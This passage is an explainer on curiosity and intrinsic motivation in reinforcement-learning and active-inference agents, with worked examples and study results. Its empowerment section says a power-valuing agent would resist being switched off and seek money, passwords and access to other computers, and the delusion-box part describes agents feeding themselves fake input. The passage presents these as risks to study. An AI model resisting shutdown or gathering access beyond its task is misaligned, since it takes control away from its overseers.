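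The Homeostatic Room is also fairly similar to the situation of a program in a data centre. If the agent's preferences are already satisfied, only the information term could give it a reason to leave, so it matters a great deal whether that term follows from minimising surprise.

### Whether the information term follows

Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics and doesn't have to be added separately. They cite *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) for the mathematics, but that paper reaches a rather different conclusion. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who wrote it, also signed the letter with Seth.

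Free energy in the present compares the agent's model with its belief after an observation. Millidge and colleagues argue that the natural way to extend this to a future step is to keep the same comparison and average it over the observations the agent expects. They call the result the free energy of the future, and it differs from expected free energy in one place:

$$F_{\text{future}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big], \qquad G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

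Here $\tilde p(o,s)$ is the agent's model with its preferences included. The free energy of the future uses the belief after the observation, *q*(*s*|*o*), where expected free energy uses the belief before it, *q*(*s*|π). Subtracting one formula from the other leaves exactly the expected information gain:

$$G(\pi) = F_{\text{future}}(\pi) - \text{expected information gain}$$

For the sign in the corridor, the free energy of the future is −0.393 + 0.693 = 0.3 if the agent reads it and 0 if it stays put. An agent that minimises this quantity therefore doesn't read the sign. It isn't curious, even though it does the same calculation for the same future with the same preferences.

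Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. They split it into a measure of how well the hidden states predict preferred observations, plus the information gain, which now counts as a cost. In the sign example, where the preference cost is fixed at 0.3, the information gain cancels out. Either way, the agent has no reason to seek information for its own sake.

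Expected free energy also lacks a property that makes free energy useful. As the first section explained, free energy is never lower than surprise, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on surprise. The free energy of the future is likewise never lower than expected surprise, but expected free energy usually is. For example, reading the sign has a score of −0.393 even though the trip adds 0.3 nats of surprise. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy while increasing the surprise that, under the theory, it must keep low.

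This doesn't refute the informal argument in Seth and colleagues' letter that information now reduces surprise later. Suppose the agent will then open one of the doors, and its prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding an empty room. If it picks a door at random, its average surprise is 1.204 nats. If it reads the sign first, the trip adds 0.3 nats and finding the food adds 0.105, for a total of 0.405. An agent that plans both steps together will read the sign even without an information term. Millidge and colleagues treat each step separately in their proof, and they expect that a full account of optimal exploration would have to connect the steps and include learning.

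Now suppose there is food behind both doors and the sign only shows which room has blue wallpaper. Reading the sign doesn't help the agent get food, so an agent without the information term ignores it. An agent with the term still reads it, because learning which room has the wallpaper is also worth 0.693 nats. Its curiosity about the wallpaper comes from the choice of an objective that rewards information. Without such an objective, minimising future surprise still produces curiosity, but only about things that help the agent get what its prior already favours. An agent whose preferences will be met whatever it does, as in the Homeostatic Room, has nothing it needs to find out.

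Millidge and colleagues try to give the information term a better foundation. They propose that an agent should minimise the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it prefers, a quantity they call the free energy of the expected future. It contains the same information term as expected free energy and also favours situations where the agent can't be sure what it will observe.

The difference affects the agent that expects light two thirds of the time. Under expected free energy, a lamp that is always lit scores 0.585 bits, and one that flickers at random and is lit for two thirds of all steps scores 0.918, so the agent prefers the steady lamp. Under the new objective, the steady lamp still scores 0.585, but the flickering one scores 0 because it matches the preferred mixture exactly, so the agent moves to it. The flickering lamp gives the agent variety, but once the agent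 knows how often the lamp is lit, it learns nothing more.

Expected free energy may still be a good objective for an agent, and Millidge and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They leave open which objective, if any, the free-energy principle requires, and note that the continuous-time version of the theory might offer a justification their analysis misses. Until someone finds such a justification, a designer who uses expected free energy is choosing to make the agent curious.

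### Agents that have the information term

Even an agent with this term may not explore. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) starts from a proof by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries that the information term has no effect on what the agent does in linear-Gaussian models. In these models, causes and effects are proportional and all the noise follows a bell curve.

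Suppose an agent is uncertain about its position, with a variance of 1, and its sensor adds noise that also has a variance of 1. One observation then provides ½ ln(1 + 1/1) = 0.347 nats of information wherever the agent goes. Every plan gets the same information bonus, so the bonus can't affect which plan the agent chooses. If the noise variance falls to 0.1 near a landmark, an observation there provides ½ ln(1 + 1/0.1) = 1.199 nats, and the agent has a reason to go there. The 2026 paper restores the bonus's effect in this way, by making the noise depend on the state. It concludes that curiosity in the linear-Gaussian case is "not a property of the objective". Curiosity also depends on whether the agent's model represents some places as more informative than others.

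The same paper tests its agents in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in two arms. When the cue lay away from the route to the preferred outcome, information pulled the agent towards the cue with a strength of 1.72 nats, while preference pulled it the other way with a strength of 4.49 nats. An agent can thus be curious in principle and still never act on its curiosity, because its preferences always outweigh it.

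In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) study this balance by multiplying the information gain by a curiosity coefficient. In the sign example, the agent reads the sign only if the coefficient is above about 0.43. They prove that an agent with enough curiosity will both reach correct beliefs and have bounded regret, meaning there is a limit on how much worse its choices are in total than the best available ones. An agent with too little curiosity settles for what looks good now and may never resolve its uncertainty, while one with too much explores needlessly. The amount needed depends on how uncertain the agent is at the start, how well observations distinguish the possibilities, and how closely the information relates to the task. The guarantee is useful to designers, but they still have to set the strength of curiosity themselves.

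Preferences can weaken exploration too. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compared four agents navigating a grid. Each had a strong or weak preference for its goal, with or without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions moved them around the grid. Helping an agent reach its goal may therefore also give it less reason to learn anything else.

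Their version of expected free energy distinguishes information about the present state from information about how the world works. If someone moves the food every morning, an agent can read the sign every day for years without learning anything that lasts. Information about how the world works stays useful, so that part of the score is more relevant to an agent that might otherwise stop learning. But it also shrinks as the agent learns. If an agent initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally probable, the first toss provides 0.193 nats of information about the bias. After a hundred tosses, the next provides only about 0.005, even though its result may still be hard to predict.

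Researchers continue to build on the split between information and preference. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) applies it to robots that learn to act and use language by exploring. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that most existing methods choose plans with specially engineered procedures, such as searching a tree of possible futures. It argues that if the free-energy principle is right, agents should ideally choose plans through the same kind of inference they use for everything else. This would make the theory more unified, but an agent that chooses plans by inference still needs an objective in which information has value.

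### Surprise minimisers in unstable games

Berseth and colleagues tested what an agent does without any information term. Their SMiRL agents, introduced in the first section, earn more reward for more familiar states. In Tetris, such an agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent trained directly on the penalty for losing. In the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs because explosions were unusual. Agents that sought novelty did worse in both games. They also did badly when controlling a simulated humanoid, which jumped off a cliff and a pedestal and so fell in as many different ways as possible.

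The SMiRL agents were active because their surroundings kept disturbing them. Berseth and colleagues measured how much of the disturbance came from the game by comparing a SMiRL agent, a novelty-seeking agent and one that acted at random. They estimated the entropy of the states each agent visited, which is the average surprise of those states and measures their variety. If the random agent encounters about as much variety as the novelty-seeking agent, the variety must come mostly from the game.

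| Game | Entropy of SMiRL agent minus random agent | Entropy of novelty-seeker minus random agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| Doom (dodging fireballs) | −7.3 | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders | −10.2 | 1.9 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

A clearly negative sum means that the game creates disorder on its own and that a skilled player can reduce it. In Berzerk, by contrast, the random agent already encountered nearly as little variety as the agent trained to avoid it, while the novelty-seeker found much more. Based on these figures, Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. In a completely static world, a SMiRL agent could idle in one place.

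The maze with the pursuing enemies is a more direct test of whether curiosity follows from minimising surprise. Reaching the safe room would have greatly reduced the agent's surprise over the whole episode, so by Seth and colleagues' reasoning the agent should have searched for the doors. But SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the room. The agent learned to search for the doors only after the researchers added a bonus for rarely visited states. Similarly, the humanoid didn't learn to walk well on a treadmill until they added a reward for novelty.

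An active-inference agent with a good model of the maze might have done better, because it could have worked out in advance that searching would help. SMiRL agents learn by trial and error, so they have to reach the safe room at least once before its benefits can affect their behaviour. A new agent in an unfamiliar place usually lacks a good model, so long-term surprise minimisation may fail to produce curiosity where the agent needs it most.

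Berseth and colleagues also gave the agent a goal by changing what it found familiar. They initialised its model with a picture of a Tetris board in a checkerboard or box pattern, and the agent arranged the pieces to resemble it. The picture works much like the preferences in active inference, and the researcher again has to supply it.

Later work has mostly used SMiRL to complement other rewards. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied it to simulated energy management, giving the SMiRL reward a weight of 0.12 alongside the usual energy reward. Energy use became steadier than without the SMiRL reward. Stability is a sensible aim in an electricity system, and the task did not require the agent to be curious.

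*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses the static world. Its agent can either seek or avoid surprise. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best, chooses between the two based on how much control the agent has over the entropy of what it observes. In simple test worlds with little entropy, the agent behaved like one built to seek surprise, and in worlds with a lot of entropy it behaved like one built to avoid it. It did well in both without any reward for the task. Such an agent should leave a dark room if there is something to find outside, but only because its designers made seeking surprise one of its two options.

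## Rewarding novelty, learning progress and control

The most direct way to make an agent curious is to reward curiosity during training. A designer can do this by adding a second reward to the one for the task:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{extrinsic reward} + \eta \times \text{intrinsic reward}$$

The agent gets the extrinsic reward for succeeding at its assigned task, such as reaching the end of a maze. The training program calculates the intrinsic reward from the agent's own predictions or situation, and the weight η sets how much this reward counts. If η is 0.1, an intrinsic reward of 5 counts as much as an extrinsic reward of 0.5.

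Researchers developed many of these rewards to help agents learn when extrinsic rewards are rare, rather than to prevent stagnation. Suppose a game gives a point only after ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time. An agent that moves at random will score about once in a million attempts, and until then it has no extrinsic reward to learn from. An intrinsic reward lets the agent learn in the meantime. It may also keep the agent exploring after it has mastered the game, depending on what exactly the designer rewards.

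### Prediction error and the noisy television

The simplest option is to reward the agent for observations that it fails to predict. The agent has a model of what will follow each action, and its reward is the surprise it should expect on average:

$$R(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(x' \mid x, a)\big]$$

Here *x* is the current situation, *a* is the action and *x*′ is what follows. Rewarding prediction error is roughly the opposite of SMiRL's reward for familiar states. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) describes the training as a contest in which the model learns to reduce the prediction error while the agent learns to act in ways that increase it. An agent in a dark room soon predicts the darkness perfectly and gets no further reward for staying.

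In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for prediction error. Many later systems measure this error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, which makes it easy to see where the method fails.

Suppose a room contains a screen and a lever. At every step the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent has watched it long enough to settle on a prediction of 0.5. No prediction does better on average, but the squared error is 0.25 whichever number appears. The lever always turns on a light, which the agent records as 1. The agent has never pulled the lever, so its first prediction is also 0.5, and each pull halves the distance between its prediction and 1.

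| Step | Error at the screen | Error at the lever | Fall in the lever's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0039 | 0.0117 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.0010 | 0.0029 |

The agent's total reward from the lever never exceeds about 0.33, no matter how many times it pulls, while a hundred steps at the screen give it 25. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore stay in front of the screen, idling even though its observations keep changing. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

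Real surroundings contain plenty of things that are as unpredictable as such a screen. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, cite an example from Pathak and colleagues' 2017 work on curiosity, in which an agent watches leaves moving in the wind. The agent can never predict the movement perfectly, so it might never look away. Schmidhuber himself later warned that rewarding prediction error may fail where large errors don't mean the agent can expect to improve.

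The reason becomes clearer if we split the expected surprise into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(x' \mid x, a)\big] = \underbrace{H(x' \mid x, a)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\text{world}\,\|\,\text{model}\big]}_{\text{what is left to learn}}$$

The first part is the randomness of the world, which learning can't reduce. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The agent expects one bit of surprise per step at the screen, all of it noise, and also gets one bit on the first pull of the lever, all of it learnable. A designer wants to reward only the second part, but the agent observes only the total.

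### Filtering out the noise

Pathak and colleagues tried to remove the noise before measuring the error. They trained a second model to work out from two consecutive observations which action the agent had taken between them. The model needs to record only the features of the scene that the agent's actions affect, so it can leave out the movement of the leaves. The curiosity reward is the error in predicting the features it records.

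This filter works less well when the agent can produce the noise itself. Suppose the screen shows a new random picture only when the agent presses a button on a remote control. A new picture is then good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the features may include the picture, and the agent can keep earning rewards by pressing the button. Jarrett and colleagues note that earlier studies found this weakness. The filter can also hide things worth learning about that the agent can't yet influence, such as the weather.

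Burda and colleagues took another approach in 2018 with random network distillation. It uses a neural network with random, fixed weights that turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers from the same observation, and the reward is its squared error:

$$R(x') = \big\| \hat f(x') - f(x') \big\|^2$$

where *f* is the fixed network and $\hat f$ is the one that learns. The numbers themselves mean nothing. But the second network has had more practice on observations that the agent has often made, so its error is smaller there. The agent doesn't have to predict which picture will come next. The coin-flip screen has only two pictures, and once the second network has learned the numbers for both, the screen earns nothing.

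A screen full of random dots is harder, because even a 10 by 10 screen of black or white dots has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible pictures, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. As Jarrett and colleagues point out, the second network may then never learn the fixed network's numbers well, and the agent can get stuck again. They also note that the method ignores how actions change the world. An agent that had seen every room in a building might find none of them novel and still not know which switch opens which door.

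Jarrett and colleagues' own solution is to measure how well the agent can explain an outcome in hindsight. They give the example of someone who bets on a six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but afterwards anyone who knows the rules can explain it by the die having shown another number. Their system learns a hidden variable that represents the die, and rewards the agent for the error that remains when its model uses that variable to reconstruct the outcome. On the coin-flip screen, the variable records the flip, so the remaining error is zero.

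The hidden variable must not depend on the agent's situation or action. Otherwise the system could copy the whole outcome into the variable, and even a new lever would earn no reward because the model could predict its effect perfectly from that variable. The system therefore penalises any such dependence. This should leave only the learnable part of the surprise, provided the system learns the right variable.

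Most of these methods became known for their results on old Atari games, especially Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring. Random network distillation beat the average human score on it in 2018 without training on human play. BYOL-Explore, the predecessor of Jarrett and colleagues' method, later reached superhuman performance on a set of such games. In 2023 their method set a record for exploring Montezuma's Revenge under "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move at random. These results showed that a curiosity reward can get an agent through a long stretch without extrinsic reward. They are weaker evidence about stagnation, because a game has a limited number of rooms and the researchers had no reason to keep the agent learning once it had explored them.

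### Learning progress

Another way to deal with noise is to reward the fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself. Oudeyer, Kaplan and others developed this idea for robots in 2007. The training program compares the agent's average error over some recent attempts at an activity with its average over the attempts before them:

$$\text{learning progress} = \bar e_{\text{earlier}} - \bar e_{\text{recent}}$$

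At the lever in the table, the average error is 0.156 over the first two pulls and 0.010 over the next two, so the learning progress is 0.146. At the screen, the average error stays at 0.25, so the learning progress is 0. The agent leaves the screen for the lever, and later leaves the lever too, because the error there can't fall much further. If the program rewards the fall in error after every pull, the rewards from the lever add up to 0.25, the entire initial error. The reward for learning progress therefore runs out by itself, at least for any one activity.

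This also helps an agent choose tasks of the right difficulty. It makes little progress on things it already knows or can't yet understand, so it practises what lies between them. *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations with incremental slowness* describes an agent that does this with video. It seeks the situation where it expects to learn fastest, learns a compact description of what happens there, then moves on. The system also prevents new descriptions from overwriting old ones.

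Progress is difficult to measure because errors fluctuate by chance. Suppose the agent settles on a prediction of 0.6 for the coin-flip screen. Its error is then 0.36 when the screen shows 0 and 0.16 when it shows 1. If two 0s precede two 1s, the program measures progress of 0.20, more than it measured at the lever, although the agent has learned nothing. These chance falls in error cancel out over time if the program also subtracts a penalty when errors rise. If it counts only the falls, the screen yields an average reward of about 0.04 per comparison indefinitely. Averaging over more attempts reduces the problem, but real progress then takes longer to detect.

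Counting only the falls would also let an agent learn the lever, forget it, and earn the same 0.25 again by relearning it. The agent could keep making progress by this measure without ever knowing more than it did the first time.

Rewarding progress also works poorly for tasks that take a long time to get easier. A beginner may try a combination lock hundreds of times without any fall in prediction error, and an agent rewarded for progress would give up long before it started to understand the mechanism. Tinker and colleagues add that measuring improvement can require a lot of computation. They describe a version that compares the probabilities of a network's weights before and after each update. This version should resist noise, but it gives one curiosity value for a whole batch of experiences, so it doesn't show which of them was worth having.

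Such a drive is also not always useful. Tinker and colleagues quote Oudeyer and Kaplan as saying that in certain applications "intrinsic openness is a weakness". For example, a robot that welds car doors should probably keep doing so even when it has nothing left to learn from the task.

### Agents that can make their own input

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered what would happen if an agent could make its own screen or dark room instead of having to find one. They imagined ideal agents with unlimited computing power and gave them a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that can replace everything the agent observes with the output of a program the agent chooses.

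One of their agents is prediction-seeking and earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It would use the box to show itself something simple, such as an endless row of zeros, and would then predict correctly every time. This is a more severe form of the dark-room problem. Neither hunger nor a prior in favour of light would get the agent out, because the box can replace the hunger signals and show the agent a lamp.

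Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has no reason to stay inside the box, because input that it has written itself provides no information about the world. The agent keeps a list of all the programs that could be producing its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and acts to reduce the total weight of those that still fit what it has seen. A much smaller version might start with eight equally likely worlds and rule out half of those left with each real observation. After three observations it would know which world it was in. If it used the box, it would see zeros in all eight worlds and rule out none. In Ring and Orseau's version the list is infinite, so no finite number of observations can reduce it to a single program.

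This seems to be the best theoretical argument for designing agents to seek knowledge rather than accurate predictions. Still, the proposal has its own noisy television problem. The programs on the list are deterministic, so the agent cannot represent a coin as random. It treats the coin-flip screen as a very long program that it learns one digit at a time. Each flip rules out about half of the remaining candidates by weight, and the agent can go on watching for ever. To avoid this, a designer would have to let some of the candidate worlds be random and use the quantity from active inference, rewarding expected information gain about which world is real.

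Real agents have limited computing power, and few have anything like a delusion box, but many can influence their own input, as with the remote control. An agent rewarded for prediction error would use a delusion box to make itself a noisy television. One rewarded for learning progress might give itself an endless series of easy puzzles and learn about nothing else, because the part of the system that chooses actions may be able to set up patterns that the part that makes predictions still has to learn.

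### Empowerment

A designer can also reward an agent for having influence over its surroundings. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives the usual definition:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{P(A)} I(A; O) = \max_{P(A)} \big[ H(O) - H(O \mid A) \big]$$

*A* is an action or a series of actions, and *O* is what the agent observes afterwards. The mutual information *I*(*A*;*O*) is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. It equals the variety of the observations, *H*(*O*), minus the variety that remains when the action is known, *H*(*O*|*A*). The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If actions have no random effects, this maximum is the base-two logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

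| Where the agent is | Variety of outcomes | Variety left once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell where every action has the same outcome | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| In front of a coin-flip screen it can't affect | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Beside a lever it can pull or leave alone | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| At a junction with eight doors to eight different rooms | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
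| At a junction where each door leads to a random one of eight rooms | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that seeks empowerment would leave the cell for the junction with the eight rooms, and it would ignore the screen because its actions don't affect the coin. So the measure solves both the dark room problem and the simplest version of the noisy television problem.

However, the agent doesn't have to use its influence. It has 3 bits of empowerment at the junction whether or not it ever opens a door, and if the rooms behind the doors are dead ends, entering one would reduce its reward. It could therefore stand idle at the junction forever. It also needs a model of what its actions do before it can calculate its empowerment, so something else may have to get it to try the doors first. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of steps considered. With eight possible actions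 per step, there are more than a billion sequences of ten actions.

Critics link empowerment to power-seeking because the two are hard to separate. If someone locks four of the eight doors, the agent's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2, and if someone switches the agent off, it falls to 0 because the agent can no longer affect anything. An agent that understood this would have a reason to keep the doors unlocked and itself switched on. Money, passwords and access to other computers would increase the number of outcomes it could bring about.

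In a related argument, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which often includes not being switched off. There, power is a means to some other goal, whereas an agent rewarded for empowerment is rewarded for having options even when it has no other use for them. The danger depends on what the agent can affect and on which outcomes the designer counts when measuring empowerment. It is fairly harmless to reward a toy robot for empowerment over the position of its own arm, but not to reward a program for empowerment over everything it could do on the internet.

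Kiefer also discusses a more radical proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for the variety of its actions and of the states that follow. An agent with four equally good actions gets 2 bits per step by choosing among them at random, and this reward never runs out. The agent avoids death because a dead agent can't vary its actions. The principle would prevent idling and repetition, but an agent can act at random forever without learning anything. If the reward also covers random changes in the world, the agent again gets one bit per step from the coin-flip screen, whereas empowerment subtracts that variety.

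People may care about several of these quantities at once. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, a game that resembles Minecraft. They measured the variety of states each player visited, along with the player's information gain and empowerment. All three correlated with better exploration in both adults and children, though in children the correlation was weaker for information gain. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. This fits the idea that players look around first and then learn to control what they have found. But the evidence is correlational, and players who make progress in such a game get better tools, which increase their empowerment whether or not they were seeking it.

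### Robots with a curiosity reward

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, which Tinker, Doya and Tani published in *Science Advances* in 2026, provides one of the clearest recent tests of what a curiosity reward adds. They trained simulated robots to follow commands such as "push red cube", with a reward made up of three parts:

$$\text{reward} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z \mid o,h)\,\|\,p(z \mid h)\big]}_{\text{curiosity}} + \underbrace{r}_{\text{extrinsic reward}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{H}(\pi)}_{\text{variety of movement}}$$

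Here *h* summarises what the robot has experienced so far, and *z* is its model's internal description of the current situation. The curiosity term measures how much the latest observation *o* changes that description, so the robots got points for changing their beliefs. Herald Business's report that they got points for wrong predictions isn't quite right, because a robot can make a wrong prediction, learn nothing from it and keep the same beliefs.

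The difference matters for the noisy television. The robot's model learns to predict its next observation while changing its description as little as possible. A coin flip doesn't help predict the next one, so training favors leaving it out of the description, in which case it produces no curiosity reward. If the model stored each flip, its beliefs would change every time and the robot would be stuck watching again. In their 2024 maze experiments, Tinker and colleagues found that noise hindered agents rewarded for prediction error, while agents rewarded for belief change coped better.

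The robot in the 2026 study looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a movable arm, a low-resolution camera and 16 touch sensors. Six verbs, six colours and five objects gave 180 possible commands. The researchers trained ten robots in each condition on 60 of these commands and tested them on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with the full curiosity reward carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands, compared with 41% for robots without it.

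This is mostly a difference in speed rather than ability. When the researchers trained the robots without curiosity for 120,000 rounds, their success rate rose to 80.8%, and the paper concludes that curiosity isn't strictly necessary for this kind of learning. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a press release from the researchers' institute in Okinawa, fairly reports that the curious robots learned in half the time. The comparison is also weak evidence about what would happen with no intrinsic reward at all. The researchers describe removing only the curiosity terms, so the other robots presumably still had the reward for varied movement.

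Part of the benefit probably came from the training set-up. Whenever a robot achieved a possible goal, even one nobody had asked for, a feedback voice named the goal. A robot that pushed the wrong object thus learned the words for what it had done. Success increased as the researchers extended the curiosity reward to more of the senses, and it was highest when the reward also covered the feedback voice. Those robots had a direct incentive to try things that would make the voice say something informative. The same reward might have achieved less without this feedback.

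The range of commands mattered at least as much as curiosity. When the researchers reduced the vocabulary to 48 possible commands and again trained the robots on a third of them, the curious robots' success rate on untrained commands fell below 30%. Robots without curiosity had reached 41% with the full vocabulary. The tests weren't identical, but the result suggests that a drive to learn has limited use when the surroundings offer too little variety to learn from.

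Halfway through training, the curious robots often ignored their commands and knocked things over. Tinker says in OIST's release that none of the tasks required this and that nobody had told the robots to play. The commands didn't include playing, but the robots were rewarded for observations that changed their beliefs, and toppling an object produces many such observations. So the play came from a drive the designers had built in, though they hadn't planned the specific behaviour.

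In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. Nine out of ten robots succeeded on the swapped commands at first, then got worse as they applied the general rule to them, and finally recovered. A designer who checked for stagnation using only the success rate would have thought these robots had stopped learning when they were learning the rule.

### Infants and networks that choose their tasks

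Poli and colleagues (2026) tested learning progress in both infants and artificial networks. The abstract, reproduced in Bownds's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026), describes an experiment with 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. According to the news site Infobae, the researchers tracked the infants' eyes as coloured shapes appeared on a screen in a learnable pattern of locations. When an infant's rate of learning fell below its own average, the infant tended to look away and find something else. Similarly, an agent rewarded for learning progress leaves the lever once it has little left to learn there.

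The researchers then trained thousands of artificial networks on 20 tasks. The most curious networks switched to another task when their rate of learning fell below a threshold, and the least curious ones switched at random. All of them mastered the 20 tasks, but the curious networks did better on tests that weren't part of their training. In this experiment, curiosity is a rule for dividing practice time among tasks that someone else has supplied. It prevents a network from spending too long on a task it has already mastered, but it can't create new tasks.

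Poli and colleagues also placed the networks in a virtual space modelled on the brain and penalised long connections, since long nerve fibres use a lot of a real brain's resources. The penalty alone didn't produce a particularly complex structure. Together with curiosity, it produced networks with densely connected modules, and the number of connections first rose and then fell, as it does in young children. Bownds, who says he isn't qualified to evaluate the details, cautions that a network can reproduce such features even if infants' brains develop differently.

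It is also uncertain how much infants benefit from following their curiosity. Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that infants aged 20 to 23 months learned new words better when curiosity guided the information they selected (*No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants’ novel word learning*). Words may be a special case, because an infant can't learn what a thing is called by investigating it and has to hear the name from someone.

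The main question about the networks is whether the less curious ones were unable to develop the same abilities or were just slower. Alireza Modirshanechi of the University of Göttingen raises it in IT之家's *研究发现：好奇心或驱动人类大脑形成复杂结构*, a Chinese news report on the study. Poli replies that both kinds of network did equally well on the training tasks, so slowness can't be the whole explanation, and he expects that more training would change little. This is a reasonable point, but equal scores on the training tasks don't show that the networks had finished changing. Tinker and colleagues' robots learned their trained commands well before they could generalise to new ones, and the robots without curiosity nearly caught up when given twice as long. Training Poli's less curious networks for longer would be a straightforward way to find out.

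## When exploration appears without a reward for it

A curiosity reward may be unnecessary if finding things out already helps the agent with its task. An agent trained only to score well has a reason to try something unfamiliar, because it might be better than anything the agent has tried so far. On this view, any task that lasts long enough leads the agent to explore without a separate reward. But an agent that values information only as a means to a better score has no reason to keep exploring once doing so would lower its score overall, so it may still end up repeating itself.

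### What a trial is worth

Researchers often study this trade-off with bandit problems, named after slot machines. On each turn, the agent pulls one of several arms, each with its own probability of paying out. Suppose there are two arms, and the known arm pays one point with probability 0.55. The agent has never tried the unknown arm, so it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every payout probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A pull of the unknown arm is therefore worth 0.50 points on average.

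With one pull left, the agent should choose the known arm, which wins by 0.55 to 0.50. With ten pulls left, it can try the unknown arm once and then stay with whichever arm looks better. If the trial pays, the agent's estimate for the unknown arm rises to 2/3 and it stays there. If the trial fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent returns to the known arm. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so the expected total is

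$$0.5 + 9 \times \Big(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.55\Big) = 5.975$$

Ten pulls of the known arm would earn only 5.5 points. Trying the other arm loses 0.05 points on the first pull and adds about 0.058 to each later one, so it is worthwhile with as few as two pulls left.

| Pulls left | Known arm every time | One trial, then the better-looking arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
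| 2 | 1.10 | 1.108 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 5.975 |
| 100 | 55.00 | 60.725 |

An agent that reconsiders after every pull can expect about 6.09 points from ten pulls, because it can still go back to the known arm if the unknown one later gives poor results. It explores without any reward for curiosity.

By the same arithmetic, if the first trial fails, the agent's best choice for the task is to pull the known arm for all nine remaining pulls. There is still about a 20% chance that the unknown arm is better, but testing it again would, on average, lose more reward than it gained. The agent therefore stops exploring and learns nothing more.

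### Agents that learn to explore from task rewards

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether an agent can learn to explore when training rewards only success at the task. They expected this to require three things. Tasks must recur, so that what the agent learns early stays useful. The agent needs a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. Training must also credit actions for rewards that come much later, which they call long-horizon credit assignment.

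Rentschler and Roberts used Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, as their agent. They trained it further to estimate the value of each possible action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards, and it took the action with the highest estimate. One task was a bandit with three arms. The other was a gridworld, a small frozen lake with holes in the ice, where reaching the goal in *t* steps earned 1/*t*. After each attempt there was a 1 in *n* chance that the bandit's payouts or the lake's layout would change, so each version lasted *n* attempts on average. The researchers rescaled all scores so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and one that already knows the best actions gets 1.

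The bandit experiment also included Thompson sampling, a standard method with built-in exploration. It draws a plausible payout for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the two-armed example, it would try the unknown arm 45% of the time at first and about 20% after one failure.

| Average attempts per task | Trained agent, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, gridworld |
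|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

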